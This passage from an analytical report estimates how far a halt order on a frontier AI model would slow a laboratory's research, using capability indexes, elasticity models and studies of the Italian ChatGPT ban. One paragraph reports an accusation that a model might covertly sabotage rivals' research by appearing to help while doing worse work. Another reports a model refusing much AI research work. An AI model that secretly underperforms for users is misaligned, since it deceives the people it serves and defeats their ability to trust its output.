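Their main score measures how efficiently a model uses experiment compute. A model scores 2 if it reaches in 20 hours a result that took the expert 40. They also scored the quality of each final result, regardless of how much of the 40 hours it took, on a scale where 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the expert's.

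| Who chose the experiments | Efficiency with experiment compute | Quality of final result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Best human expert | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0.45 | 0.89 |

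Models with nearly equal index scores can differ widely in these efficiencies. Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 are less than half a point apart on the Epoch index, but Opus 4.8 was almost twice as efficient. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are also within a point, and Opus 5 was more than twice as efficient. So an open-weight model that trails by four months on the index may be considerably further behind at choosing experiments.

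In the table, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below Opus 4.8 at choosing experiments, the skill the agents most lacked. The change of model in the rerun by Kirgis and colleagues may therefore not have improved that skill.

A laboratory that had to stop using Opus 5.5 would keep 75% of its efficiency with Fable 5.1 (1.72/2.30), 70% with GPT-6 Astra and 56% with Opus 5. It would keep only 26% with GLM 5.3, but it could keep 43% by using human experts alone. Human work therefore sets a floor for this part of the job, as it does for research as a whole.

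The final results differ much less than the figures in the efficiency column. GLM 5.3 reached 0.89 of the expert's result and Opus 5.5 reached 1.14. A weaker model mostly reaches a similar result but uses more of the budget, so losing the strongest model would hurt most in laboratories where researchers already wait for machines to run experiments. It may also hurt more at the frontier, where projects often aim for the last few per cent of a result.

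Since December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, efficiency has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch index (interval 3.1 to 8.8). Before that, a doubling took 15.7 points. At the newer rate, a four-point gap, such as the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, cuts efficiency by about 45%. Jaffe and Sherburn trust this trend more than any single model's score. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because models' performance varies widely between tasks.

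A predecessor may be able to make up some of the gap by thinking longer. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 produce at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, and they could no longer distinguish it statistically from Opus 5.5. The attempts cost 53% more in total. The interval for the gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

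TasteVal's tasks are easier than real research in some ways. They fit on one chip, and the model gets a fast, accurate score showing whether an experiment helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5 fell to 49% of its earlier value, and that of the much weaker Opus 4.5 fell to 40%. The ratio between the two models changed much less, so the comparison between a halted model and its substitute may be more reliable than either model's score against humans. TasteVal also doesn't test how well models choose problems to work on. In a sample of 540 submitted solutions, none contained a component that was new to the literature.

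### Models that nobody outside has tested

These scores are all for public models, but a developer's researchers may be using a newer one. A halt order against an unreleased model could therefore remove more capability than the public scores suggest.

This affects the substitutes unequally. Suppose OpenAI's internal model in September had been three months ahead of GPT-6 Astra, or 3.5 points at the usual pace. If OpenAI had halted it, staff could have gone back to Astra and lost 3.5 points. Fable 5.1, the nearest rival's model, was 2 points behind Astra, so it would have been 5.5 points behind the internal model. Anthropic may have had a better internal model too, but OpenAI's staff couldn't have used it.

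### Which substitutes a laboratory can really use

Most of the doubt is about the rival's model, since the laboratory can run the other substitutes on its own machines.

The first obstacle to using a rival's model is contractual. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all had terms of service that restrict the use of their models to develop competing ones. A narrow reading would stop a customer from training a new model on the rival's outputs but still allow ordinary help with code. A broad reading would cover most of an AI laboratory's work. The rival would choose how strictly to enforce its terms against a competitor that had just lost its strongest model.

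A substitute model may also refuse the work. Buntz reports that Kirgis and colleagues could not fully test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic deliberately limits the model's help with frontier AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn left Fable 5 out of TasteVal after it refused many requests across most of their tasks. Its successors, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, each refused only one of the eight tasks. Still, a rival's model with safeguards like these is less useful to an AI laboratory than its index score suggests.

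Jeremy Howard, a prominent AI researcher, made a stronger accusation in June 2026, in posts that Willison (2026) reproduced. He wrote that Anthropic was using its own top model for frontier research and had said it would "sabotage others who try". He was arguing for a rule on who may use the best model, and the posts don't quote Anthropic. His claim about Anthropic's own research fits what the company publishes about its use of Claude. The two research teams' experience supports the claim that Anthropic restricts this work for others, but they describe limits and refusals, which a user can see. Sabotage would mean that the model appeared to help while doing worse work. Neither team was looking for that, and it would be much harder to detect, so their experience doesn't show whether it happens.

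Using a rival's model through a cloud company could reduce the exposure of unpublished code to that rival. Fable 5.2 is available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic, according to TecAdmin. Cloud access would help OpenAI more than it would help Google's competitors in general, and it wouldn't necessarily get around Anthropic's terms or the model's refusals.

Suppliers can also cut off access. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the cut-off date, about eleven weeks later. A halted laboratory might get less notice than Cursor, because it would be a competitor from its first day as a customer.

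The last obstacle is capacity. A large laboratory that moved all its agents to a rival's API would need an enormous amount of computing power at short notice, which the rival wants for its own research and customers. The laboratory might also pay more. Where Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on the Artificial Analysis index, TRT Haber reports average costs of $3.26 per task for Astra and $7.63 for Fable 5.1.

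Open-weight models avoid all of these obstacles except capacity, which the laboratory can ease by using the machines that ran the halted model. But the top models released in November 2026, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, all had closed weights, so the best open-weight model may have fallen further behind for now.

An estimate for an order that covers all of a developer's models should therefore not rely on the rival's model, at least for the most sensitive work. For OpenAI in September, the gap to Astra would have been 2 points with Fable 5.1 but about 9 points, or nearly eight months of progress, with Kimi K3. The gap would have been somewhat smaller than that with a newer open-weight model such as GLM 5.3.

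## Converting a capability gap into research speed

The research speed a laboratory loses by giving up 2 or 10 index points of capability depends on how much each point speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues have made the most explicit attempt to estimate that effect. They wanted to know when AI progress would become self-reinforcing, but their calculation can be reversed to estimate how much a halt would slow research.

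### The loop between models and research

In the model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Algorithms are measured by their efficiency, which doubles when the same capability takes half as much training compute. Research effort is a single quantity that combines people, experiment compute, and AI running on inference compute.

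The model leaves open exactly how those inputs combine, because nobody knows how people and AI differ as researchers. It needs only elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. Progress feeds itself when

*r* × *b* × *c* > 1

- *c* is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency.
- *b* is the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability.
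- *r* is the return to research. It equals *m* / (1 − *n*), where *m* is the elasticity of the rate of algorithmic improvement with respect to effort, and *n* is its elasticity with respect to the efficiency already reached. A low *n* means that each improvement makes the next one much harder to find.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even when staff and compute stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

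They have some data for two of the three terms. Across Epoch's models, *c* is about 6.5 when capability is the exponential of the ECI score, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. For *r*, they note that efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have staff and experiment compute at the leading laboratories. That makes *r* about 1, so effort has had to double with each doubling of efficiency to keep the growth rate steady.

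The threshold for *b* is then 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Capability is defined so that *b* is approximately the productivity gain per index point, which makes the threshold about 15% per point. If a laboratory doubles its algorithmic efficiency and its models gain 4.5 points, a 15% gain per point means those models double research effort, just enough for the next doubling. At 9% per point, they raise effort only about 1.5 times, and people or compute from outside the loop must supply the rest.

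Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. The researchers assume that AI gave no clear uplift then. If staff are now four times as productive, as Anthropic's survey for Claude Mythos Preview suggested, each point multiplies productivity by the sixteenth root of 4, or about 1.09. This 9% gain is below the threshold, so they conclude that AI progress is probably not yet feeding itself.

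### How weak the 9% and the 15% are

Cunningham and colleagues write that they have "almost no evidence" for *b*. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes people's output, which is only one input to research. The figures in the calculation also don't quite match, because the survey was about Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap is measured to Opus 4.8.

Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, which is only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

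These estimates are all averages over more than a year, and a halt removes the most recent points. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, which would make the latest points worth more than the average. The gain per point could also fall, because AI probably helps with some algorithms much more than others, and some of those have little room to improve. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can only get twice as fast. Once AI has improved the easy parts, the remaining ones limit overall progress.

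The 15% threshold is also unstable, mostly because *r* is uncertain. One estimate in the paper's own survey of the evidence puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year across all stages of development. If effort still tripled each year, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7%, below the paper's 9% figure. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, *r* is smaller and the threshold is higher. The paper's conclusion that progress isn't feeding itself could be right, but these estimates are too uncertain to confirm it.

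A second method estimates *b* without surveys. Cunningham and colleagues model the AI part of research effort as inference compute multiplied by capability to the power γ. If laboratories spend efficiently, *b* equals γ times the share of research spending that goes to inference. Older estimates put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, so one index point is worth about as much as 16% to 35% more inference compute.

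Nobody outside the laboratories knows what share of all research spending goes to inference, but the formula gives the share that each value of *b* implies. A *b* of 0.09 implies 30% to 60%, and a *b* of 0.15 implies at least half. Those shares seem high for 2026, when salaries and experiments presumably still take most of the money, which suggests that *b* is well below 0.09. This check is rough because the estimates of γ come from dividing the results of two studies that used different tasks and older models.

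### From index points to residual speed

If each point multiplies research speed by the same factor, then losing several points divides it by that factor several times. This gives a simple conversion:

residual research speed ≈ exp(−*b* × gap in points)

The formula assumes that halving research effort halves the pace of progress. If extra effort is partly wasted, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work, losing effort slows progress less. With an *m* of 0.5, a residual speed of 0.66 would rise to its square root, 0.81.

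The table applies the formula using both of Cunningham and colleagues' figures. The 15% column describes a laboratory on the edge of self-sustaining acceleration and is not an estimate of where laboratories are today.

| Step back | Gap in points | *b* = 0.09 | *b* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 4.7 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Typical step between index leaders | 2 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
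| Four months of progress, the usual open-weight lag | 4.67 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 to Fable 5.1 | 10 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Nine months of progress | 10.5 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

The rates in the first two rows are believable, but those for the Fable pair are not. At 9% per point, Anthropic's research would have become about 2.5 times as fast when its staff moved from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. At 15%, it would have become 4.5 times as fast. A few days before Fable 5.2 was released, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled compared with the period before October 2025, and that doubling took a series of new models. Some of the ten points may reflect skills that matter little for research, but the 9% figure would be believable only if most of them did.

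### Where the formula breaks down

Residual speed has a floor of 1 divided by the uplift from all AI. The exponential formula falls toward zero as the gap grows, so it must be wrong for large enough gaps.

The gap at which the formula fails depends on the total uplift. The middle estimate for a leading developer is 1.5 if speed means how fast its models improve. METR's central figures imply about 2.1 for research alone, if larger training runs supplied half of the earlier pace. The 2.1 figure is the fairer test here because *b* is about research effort. The table shows the largest gap the formula can handle before it reaches the floor, and what *b* would be if the uplift had built up evenly over Cunningham and colleagues' 16 points.

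| Uplift from all AI | Floor | Gap at the floor, *b* = 0.09 | Gap at the floor, *b* = 0.15 | Average *b* over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 4.5 points | 2.7 points | 0.025 |
| 2.1 | 0.48 | 8.2 points | 4.9 points | 0.046 |
| 4 (the staff survey) | 0.25 | 15.4 points | 9.2 points | 0.087 |

An uplift of 1.5 and a *b* of 0.15 can't both be right. Together they imply that all of AI's benefit came from the last 2.7 points, about ten weeks of progress, and that any older model was no better than no AI. Even an uplift of 2.1 with a *b* of 0.09 implies that a model from seven months ago is worthless for research. By May 2026 Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, so its models from that spring were surely of some use.

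A figure of 9% per point therefore implies a total uplift close to the staff survey's. With the lower uplifts that METR's evidence supports, *b* should be around 0.05 for research alone, though this is a judgement. Rising returns would push *b* up, while newer models have stretched the point range beyond 16, which pulls the average down. A sensible range for *b* is about 0.02 to 0.09.

At 0.05 per point, the residual speed is 0.90 for a 2-point gap, 0.79 for a 4.67-point gap and 0.61 for the 10-point gap between the two Fable models. If the uplift on research is only 1.5, the residual speed can't fall below 1/1.5, or 0.67, so 0.67 replaces 0.61.

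### Slower research, less slow models

Models also improve because developers train them with more compute, and a halt on using a model for research doesn't necessarily stop that. Cunningham and colleagues multiply algorithmic efficiency by training compute, so the same 6.5 applies to both. Tripling efficiency in a year adds about 7 points. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which adds 9 to 10.5. The total of 16 to 18 points a year is somewhat above the 14 that Epoch observes, but close enough for a rough split.

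On these numbers, algorithmic research supplies about 42% of the progress. If that research slows to 0.79 of its former speed, the best models still improve at 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.79, or about 0.91, of their former rate.

Research probably accounts for a larger share of progress at a laboratory where research has sped up and compute growth has not. If Anthropic's pace has gone from 1 to 1.9, and larger training runs still contribute 0.5, research now contributes the other 1.4, or 74%. The same slowdown in research would then leave its models improving at 0.85 of their former pace.

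This cushion exists only if training runs continue and new compute keeps arriving. An order that also ends customer use cuts the revenue that pays for the compute. Cunningham and colleagues include that link in a larger version of their model, in which better AI models earn more revenue, which buys more chips.

The effects of algorithms and compute may not simply multiply. Some evidence suggests that new algorithms help more in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which algorithmic progress stops being useful once it gets ahead of the available training compute. A laboratory in that position could slow its research for a while without slowing the improvement of its models.

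### The delay from a halt

For a halt of *D* days, the calendar delay is

delay = *D* × (1 − residual speed)

A laboratory that works at 0.79 of its normal speed for 91 days does about 72 days' worth of research, so it ends the halt 19 days behind. Its models are delayed by less than that because they depend partly on compute. The table uses a *b* of 0.05 and both estimates of the research share.

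| Gap in points | Residual research speed | Research delay from a 91-day halt | Delay to the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 9 days | 4 to 6 days |
| 4.67 | 0.79 | 19 days | 8 to 14 days |
| 10 | 0.61 | 36 days | 15 to 26 days |

The delay formula holds only while there is a fixed gap between the model researchers are using and the one they would be using without the halt. A better substitute narrows the gap. If the order also bars the laboratory from using any successor, the gap widens every month, because the staff would otherwise have moved on to newer models.

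Suppose the laboratory can use only a fixed substitute model 4.67 points behind its halted one, and that without the halt its models would have gained 14 points over the year. At a *b* of 0.05, those gains would have doubled its research speed by the end of the year. After twelve months on the substitute, the laboratory has done as much research as it would otherwise have finished in about 230 days. That puts it 135 days behind, compared with 76 under the simple formula. For a three-month halt the difference is small, with a delay of 24 days compared with 19 under the simple formula.

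### If the returns to capability are steep

So far *b* has been modest. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out a scenario in which capability matters far more. His model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. Capability *F* runs from 0 to 1, and progress depends on the research model and on research compute:

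pace = θ × 10^*F* × (research compute)^0.5

Here θ is a constant that Gan fits to the 18 months. For the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the top of the range as at the start. Compute has a weaker effect. In the companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) notes that halving the share of compute that goes to research cuts the pace to 71% of what it was.

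On Gan's curve, stepping back to a weaker research model multiplies the pace by 10^(−step), where the step is a fraction of his capability range. This is the same exponential as before with a different scale, and crossing the full range changes the pace tenfold. A tenfold rise would take about 26 points on the Epoch index at a *b* of 0.09, and 46 at 0.05. Gan doesn't place his range on that index, so the comparison gives only a sense of how steep his curve is.

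How much a given step back slows research depends entirely on how steeply research speed rises across the range. If research at the top were only twice as fast as at the start, a step back of 15% of the range would leave a residual speed of 0.90. With Gan's tenfold rise, the residual speed is 0.71, and with a hundredfold rise it would be 0.50.

A gap stated in months hides this, because the same number of months can contain very different amounts of progress. The scenario speeds up as it goes. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, notes that capability reaches the halfway point only after about 15 of the 18 months. Applying his equations to a laboratory that has to go back to its model from four months earlier gives:

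| Month of the halt | Capability lost, as a share of the range | Residual research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7% | 0.85 |
| 12 | 15% | 0.71 |
| 18 | 59% | 0.26 |

Freezing the research model slows research much more than keeping it a fixed distance behind the laboratory's best. Suppose the halt comes at month 12. If the researchers' model always stays 15% of the range behind the best model, the laboratory reaches the end of the range about two months late. If the researchers have to keep using the month-8 model, the laboratory gets there more than seven months late. In this second case, its research speed relative to the path without a halt falls from 0.71 at month 12 to 0.45 at month 15 and 0.14 at month 18. It still makes progress only because its compute keeps doubling every six months.

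That growth in compute can also make up for part of a delay. When Gan models a complete 12-month halt to capability research at the start of the scenario, the laboratory finishes only 5.2 months late because it resumes with four times the compute. A laboratory with flat compute would not recover this way.

The scenario is a poor guide to how much a halt would slow research today. Gan's table of parameters lists its tenfold rise as an assumption, and the 18 months come from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Today's models also haven't reached its starting point. It still shows that one value of *b* can't be used for long. If the gain per point rises as models improve, an order that cuts a laboratory's speed by a tenth this year could halve it in a later year, with the same wording and the same gap in months.

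### Measuring the gain per point

Giving a new model to randomly chosen teams first would show what a halt removes, and it would also measure *b*. The laboratory would only need to divide the difference between teams with and without the model by the gap in index points. Cunningham and colleagues list a randomised trial of the benefit of extra capability among the data they would most like to have.

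The best time to measure *b* with such a trial is right after an unusually large jump in capability, because a larger gap makes different values of *b* easier to distinguish. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are one point apart, so a *b* of 0.05 predicts a 5% difference between teams and a *b* of 0.09 predicts 9%. Research output varies so much from team to team that a month or two of data would hardly be enough to distinguish the two. The Fable models are ten points apart, so the same values predict that the team with the stronger model works 1.6 or 2.5 times as fast, and a fairly small trial could distinguish those predictions.

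Teams would also share code and results, so those with the old model would benefit from the new one, and the measured difference between them would be too small. The compute a team saves in reaching a fixed result would be a better measure of progress than the amount of code it writes, because it matches the definition of algorithmic efficiency used to model research speed.

Laboratories could help without running a trial by publishing the share of their research budget that goes to inference. Multiplying that share by an updated estimate of γ gives *b*. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. This would be easy to run but would have the usual problems of staff surveys.

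Benchmarks of research skill can measure the gain per point for one part of the work. On TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn found that efficiency with experiment compute has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0. At 14 points a year, that gives a *b* of about 0.20 for choosing experiments, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.35, which is probably above Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for research as a whole. The quality of the final results has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, which gives a *b* of about 0.04.

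Which of the two figures is more accurate for a given laboratory depends on what limits its research. If its models choose most of the experiments and those experiments wait for computers, the higher figure is more relevant. If people still choose the experiments, as they mostly do for the larger decisions, a weaker model slows research much less.

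## Allowing for freed computing power, saved work and adaptation

The conversion from index points gives a single speed for the whole halt, but the actual speed changes from week to week. Staff lose extra time while they switch models, then recover some of it as they find uses for spare chips. Most of the slowdown ends when a successor arrives.

### More copies of a weaker model

Keeping the chips that ran the halted model helps less than it seems to, because the conversion formula already assumes the same inference compute before and after the halt. If the predecessor needs as much compute per task as the halted model did, the same chips run the same number of copies, with no compute left over.

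The developer can run extra copies if the substitute needs less computing power, as a smaller model from the same family would. It can also run them on chips that served customers. If the order ends customer use, some of those chips become free, though many customers would presumably move to the developer's other models and keep those chips busy.

Cunningham and colleagues' model gives a rough estimate of the effect. One index point is worth about 16% to 35% more inference compute, so making up a 4.67-point gap (four months of progress) takes two to four times as much compute. If each point raises productivity by 5%, doubling inference compute multiplies research speed by 1.12 to 1.26. This would raise the laboratory's residual research speed from 0.79 to between 0.89 and 1.

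A second estimate comes from *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, Forethought, the research organisation that published it, asked five AI researchers to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in mental work would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast. If every doubling of mental work has the same effect, each one multiplies the speed of progress by 1.07 to 1.36, which is close to the first estimate. But this relies on five people's guesses about an imaginary company. The average could also be too high or too low, because the first doubling is probably worth more than the last and faster thinking is more useful than extra copies.

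Running more copies of a much cheaper model would probably make up for less of the gap than a calculation from cost implies. OpenAI puts the cost per task of GPT-6.2 Sol at about a fifth of GPT-6.2 Astra's. If cost reflects computing power, five times as many copies of Sol would offset a gap of 5 to 11 points, far more than the likely gap between the two. But a sensible laboratory has already moved to the cheaper model every job where several cheap attempts work better than one expensive attempt, so the jobs still running on the strongest model are mostly the ones where extra copies don't help.

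The laboratory could instead use spare chips for experiments. Most of the researchers Forethought interviewed said the main limit on progress was how long experiments take to run, and one said experiments were already backlogged. Extra chips mostly speed up large experiments, because small ones usually take longer to code than to run. A weaker coding model therefore slows small experiments. Laboratories can't always replace large experiments with small ones. One interviewee said that training on people's ratings of a model's answers works on GPT-3 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2.

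### When several attempts match one better attempt

Suppose the halted model solves 60% of a set of coding tasks at the first attempt and its predecessor solves 30%. If a test shows whether a solution works, staff can run the predecessor several times and keep any solution that passes. With *k* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^*k*

Three attempts give 66%, slightly better than the halted model, for three times the computing power.

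Attempts by copies of the same model are seldom independent, though. Suppose the predecessor has a 60% chance of solving each task in the easier half on any attempt, and no chance of solving those in the harder half. Its success rate on a first attempt is still 30%, but three attempts solve only 47% of the tasks, and no number of attempts can solve more than 50%. A laboratory can't tell which case it is in from the first-attempt score alone.

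Long tasks make this worse. If every step must succeed, a model that gets 98% of steps right finishes a 20-step task 67% of the time, while one that gets 95% right finishes it 36% of the time. Three attempts by the weaker model make up the difference. For a 100-step task the rates are 13% and 0.6%, and matching the stronger model takes 24 attempts. Staff can avoid much of this extra work by testing partway through and repeating only the part that failed, but somebody has to write those tests.

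When results can't be checked automatically, people have to review the extra attempts. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer, more code updates needed revision, and the firms' software output rose by less than their coding. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* reports a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Over three generations of AI tools, code changes rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. Both studies measure the effects of adding AI, and neither compares many weak attempts with one strong attempt, but they suggest that a laboratory that makes up for a weaker model with more attempts will get much less finished research than the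 number of attempts implies.

Choosing a research direction is the hardest case because it takes months to see whether the research succeeds. If a weaker model proposes ten directions, people have to judge all ten, with no quick way to find the best.

### The limits of parallel research

Phil Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that successive doublings of inference compute can't all multiply speed by the same amount. The estimate of 1.12 to 1.26 per doubling assumes that they do. Trammell points out that a second team repeating the first team's research adds almost nothing. In his model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the ability to divide, coordinate and combine the work. Past some number of researchers, adding more does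 nothing until that ability improves.

He gives two main reasons for the ceiling. The first is that some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and more chips can run more sequences at once but can't shorten a sequence. The second is that researchers have to avoid duplicating work and learn from one another's results. Under Brooks's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends to teams of people and AI, communication effort grows with the square of team size. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people, and a team of 20 has 190. AI copies are easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share their logs directly. But they also tend to make the same mistakes, so each extra copy adds less.

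Trammell doesn't measure the ceiling, so the numbers in this example are invented. A project takes 40 days with the halted model, with 16 days of AI work that the laboratory can split among copies and 24 days of experiments that must run in sequence. The predecessor does the AI work half as fast. Each additional set of copies adds half as much as the previous set.

| Model and number of copies | AI work | Experiments | Total | Speed compared with the halted model |
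|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halted model, one set | 16 days | 24 days | 40 days | 1 |
| Predecessor, one set | 32 days | 24 days | 56 days | 0.71 |
| Predecessor, two sets | 21 days | 24 days | 45 days | 0.88 |
| Predecessor, four sets | 17 days | 24 days | 41 days | 0.97 |

The first extra set recovers more than half of the loss, and the next two together recover less than a third. If the predecessor also chooses experiments badly and needs two more rounds of three days each, the project takes 47 days with four sets, a speed of 0.85. Adding more copies would not remove the six days those rounds take.

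The ceiling may not matter much yet. Trammell thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually been the tighter limit, but he warns about very fast growth in the number of AI researchers. A laboratory that has recently multiplied its agents could already be close to its ceiling, so extra copies after a halt would add almost nothing. Going back a generation may also lower the ceiling, since newer models can be better at managing other agents. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as better than earlier models at handing work to subagents (copies it starts for part of a job) without being told to.

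Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and noting the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work. Running this test with both the strongest model and its predecessor would show directly how many copies of the predecessor replace one copy of the strongest model.

### What the halted model leaves behind

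The code and tools that a model built keep working after it is halted, and the results of its experiments remain available. Some of the speed that staff attribute to the strongest model comes from this accumulated work, which the substitute can also use. The conversion formula treats all of that speed as lost, so it somewhat overstates the slowdown. Experiments that the halted model had already designed also help. If three weeks of them are queued, the machines stay busy for three weeks, although the plans may not be revised as well as before.

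This advantage shrinks with time, because old results are relevant to fewer of the new questions. It can even become a burden, because the predecessor has to maintain code that a better model wrote, and staff who approved the code without reading it closely may not understand it well enough to help.

Saved outputs can also be training data. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher might write worked solutions to thousands of problems, and the student learns to produce similar ones. This often takes much less computing power than getting the student to the same ability without a teacher. But the student learns only what the outputs show, and a small student may not be able to learn all of that. After a halt, the teacher can't produce more outputs, so the developer has only those already saved.

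Developers already train on other models' outputs. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on data from other models. One researcher Forethought interviewed thought the best use of a large AI workforce would be writing training data for the next model, so that a single model learns what many copies can do together. Outsiders don't know how many index points such data adds at a leading laboratory. If it closed half of a 4.67-point gap, the residual research speed would rise from 0.79 to 0.89.

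The gain could come quite soon, because a laboratory can train an existing model further instead of starting from scratch. Chan and colleagues mention this as a possible way around long training runs, but say it is unclear how far it can go. If the halted model was stopped because of a fault in its behaviour, training other models on its outputs may pass the fault on, so a halt order may have to specify whether it covers those models.

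A new model helps much more than a distilled predecessor. If the halt covers only the named model and the next one is already in training, the slowdown lasts until that model is ready. The laboratory then works at least as fast as before the halt, provided the successor is at least as good as the halted model. It remains slightly behind where it would have been, because slower research delayed the successor. A two-week delay equals about half an index point, which reduces research speed by less than 3%.

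### Lost days and recovery

Switching models takes seconds, but the instructions and tools that staff built around the halted model may not suit the substitute. Anthropic advises developers moving to Opus 5 to remove their old instructions about checking work, because these make it check too much. Staff who had to go back from Opus 5 to an earlier model would need to restore those instructions, and probably to spell out again when the model should hand work to other agents. Laboratories adjust to new models every few months, so they know how to do this, and going back is easier if they kept the old set-up.

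A substitute model is usually available from the first day of a halt. When the US directive of June 2026 cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Willison quoted Anthropic's statement that access to all its other models would continue.

The closest thing to a controlled study of losing an AI tool comes from Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023. The ban lasted about four weeks. Economists have used public GitHub records to compare how programmers' activity changed in Italy and in nearby countries over the same days. ChatGPT was then a chatbot that answered questions about code, so this evidence comes from a very different generation of tools.

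Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. They mainly measured whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program that others can install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, a drop of 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. Releases recovered over the next three working days. Searches for tools that get around internet blocks jumped in Italy, and they thought the time users spent getting around the ban probably caused the dip.

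The evidence for this apparent pattern of lost days followed by recovery is weak. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users without an organisation. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the first paper. It covers more than 36,000 users in four countries, treated and control combined, and compares the four working days before the ban with the four after it. Overall output didn't change significantly. Users closed fewer issues (reports of bugs or requested changes), while less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the rival chatbots Claude and Bard stayed available throughout, so the ban was more like an order against one named model than an order against all AI.

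A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found that code output fell by 6.4% without ChatGPT. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the four-week ban, during it and for four weeks afterwards, and measured output as new projects, code changes and proposed changes combined. It also found that novices gained most from ChatGPT, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that novices did better without it. Four weeks is a more sensible period for software work than four days, so 6.4% is probably the better estimate of the average effect, but it doesn't show whether the loss shrank as people adapted.

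Both results probably understate what ChatGPT users lost. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lists the limits of the 36,000-user study, which mostly apply to the longer study too. The ban was short, some developers got around it, and not all developers in the study had used ChatGPT before. If only a quarter had, a 6.4% average loss would mean a loss of about 26% for those who had.

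Dependence has grown a lot since then, as the refusals in the second trial by Becker and colleagues showed. ChatGPT outages provide newer evidence, though from other kinds of users. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, found that small investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages, measured in five-minute intervals. These investors had no time to adapt, so the figure shows only the immediate effect. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper on the December 2024 outage, describes Reddit users' frustration and improvised coping but doesn't measure lost work.

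A reasonable guess is that an AI laboratory that keeps a good predecessor model would lose a few days of research. This guess is based more on how laboratories work than on these studies.

### One laboratory over nine months

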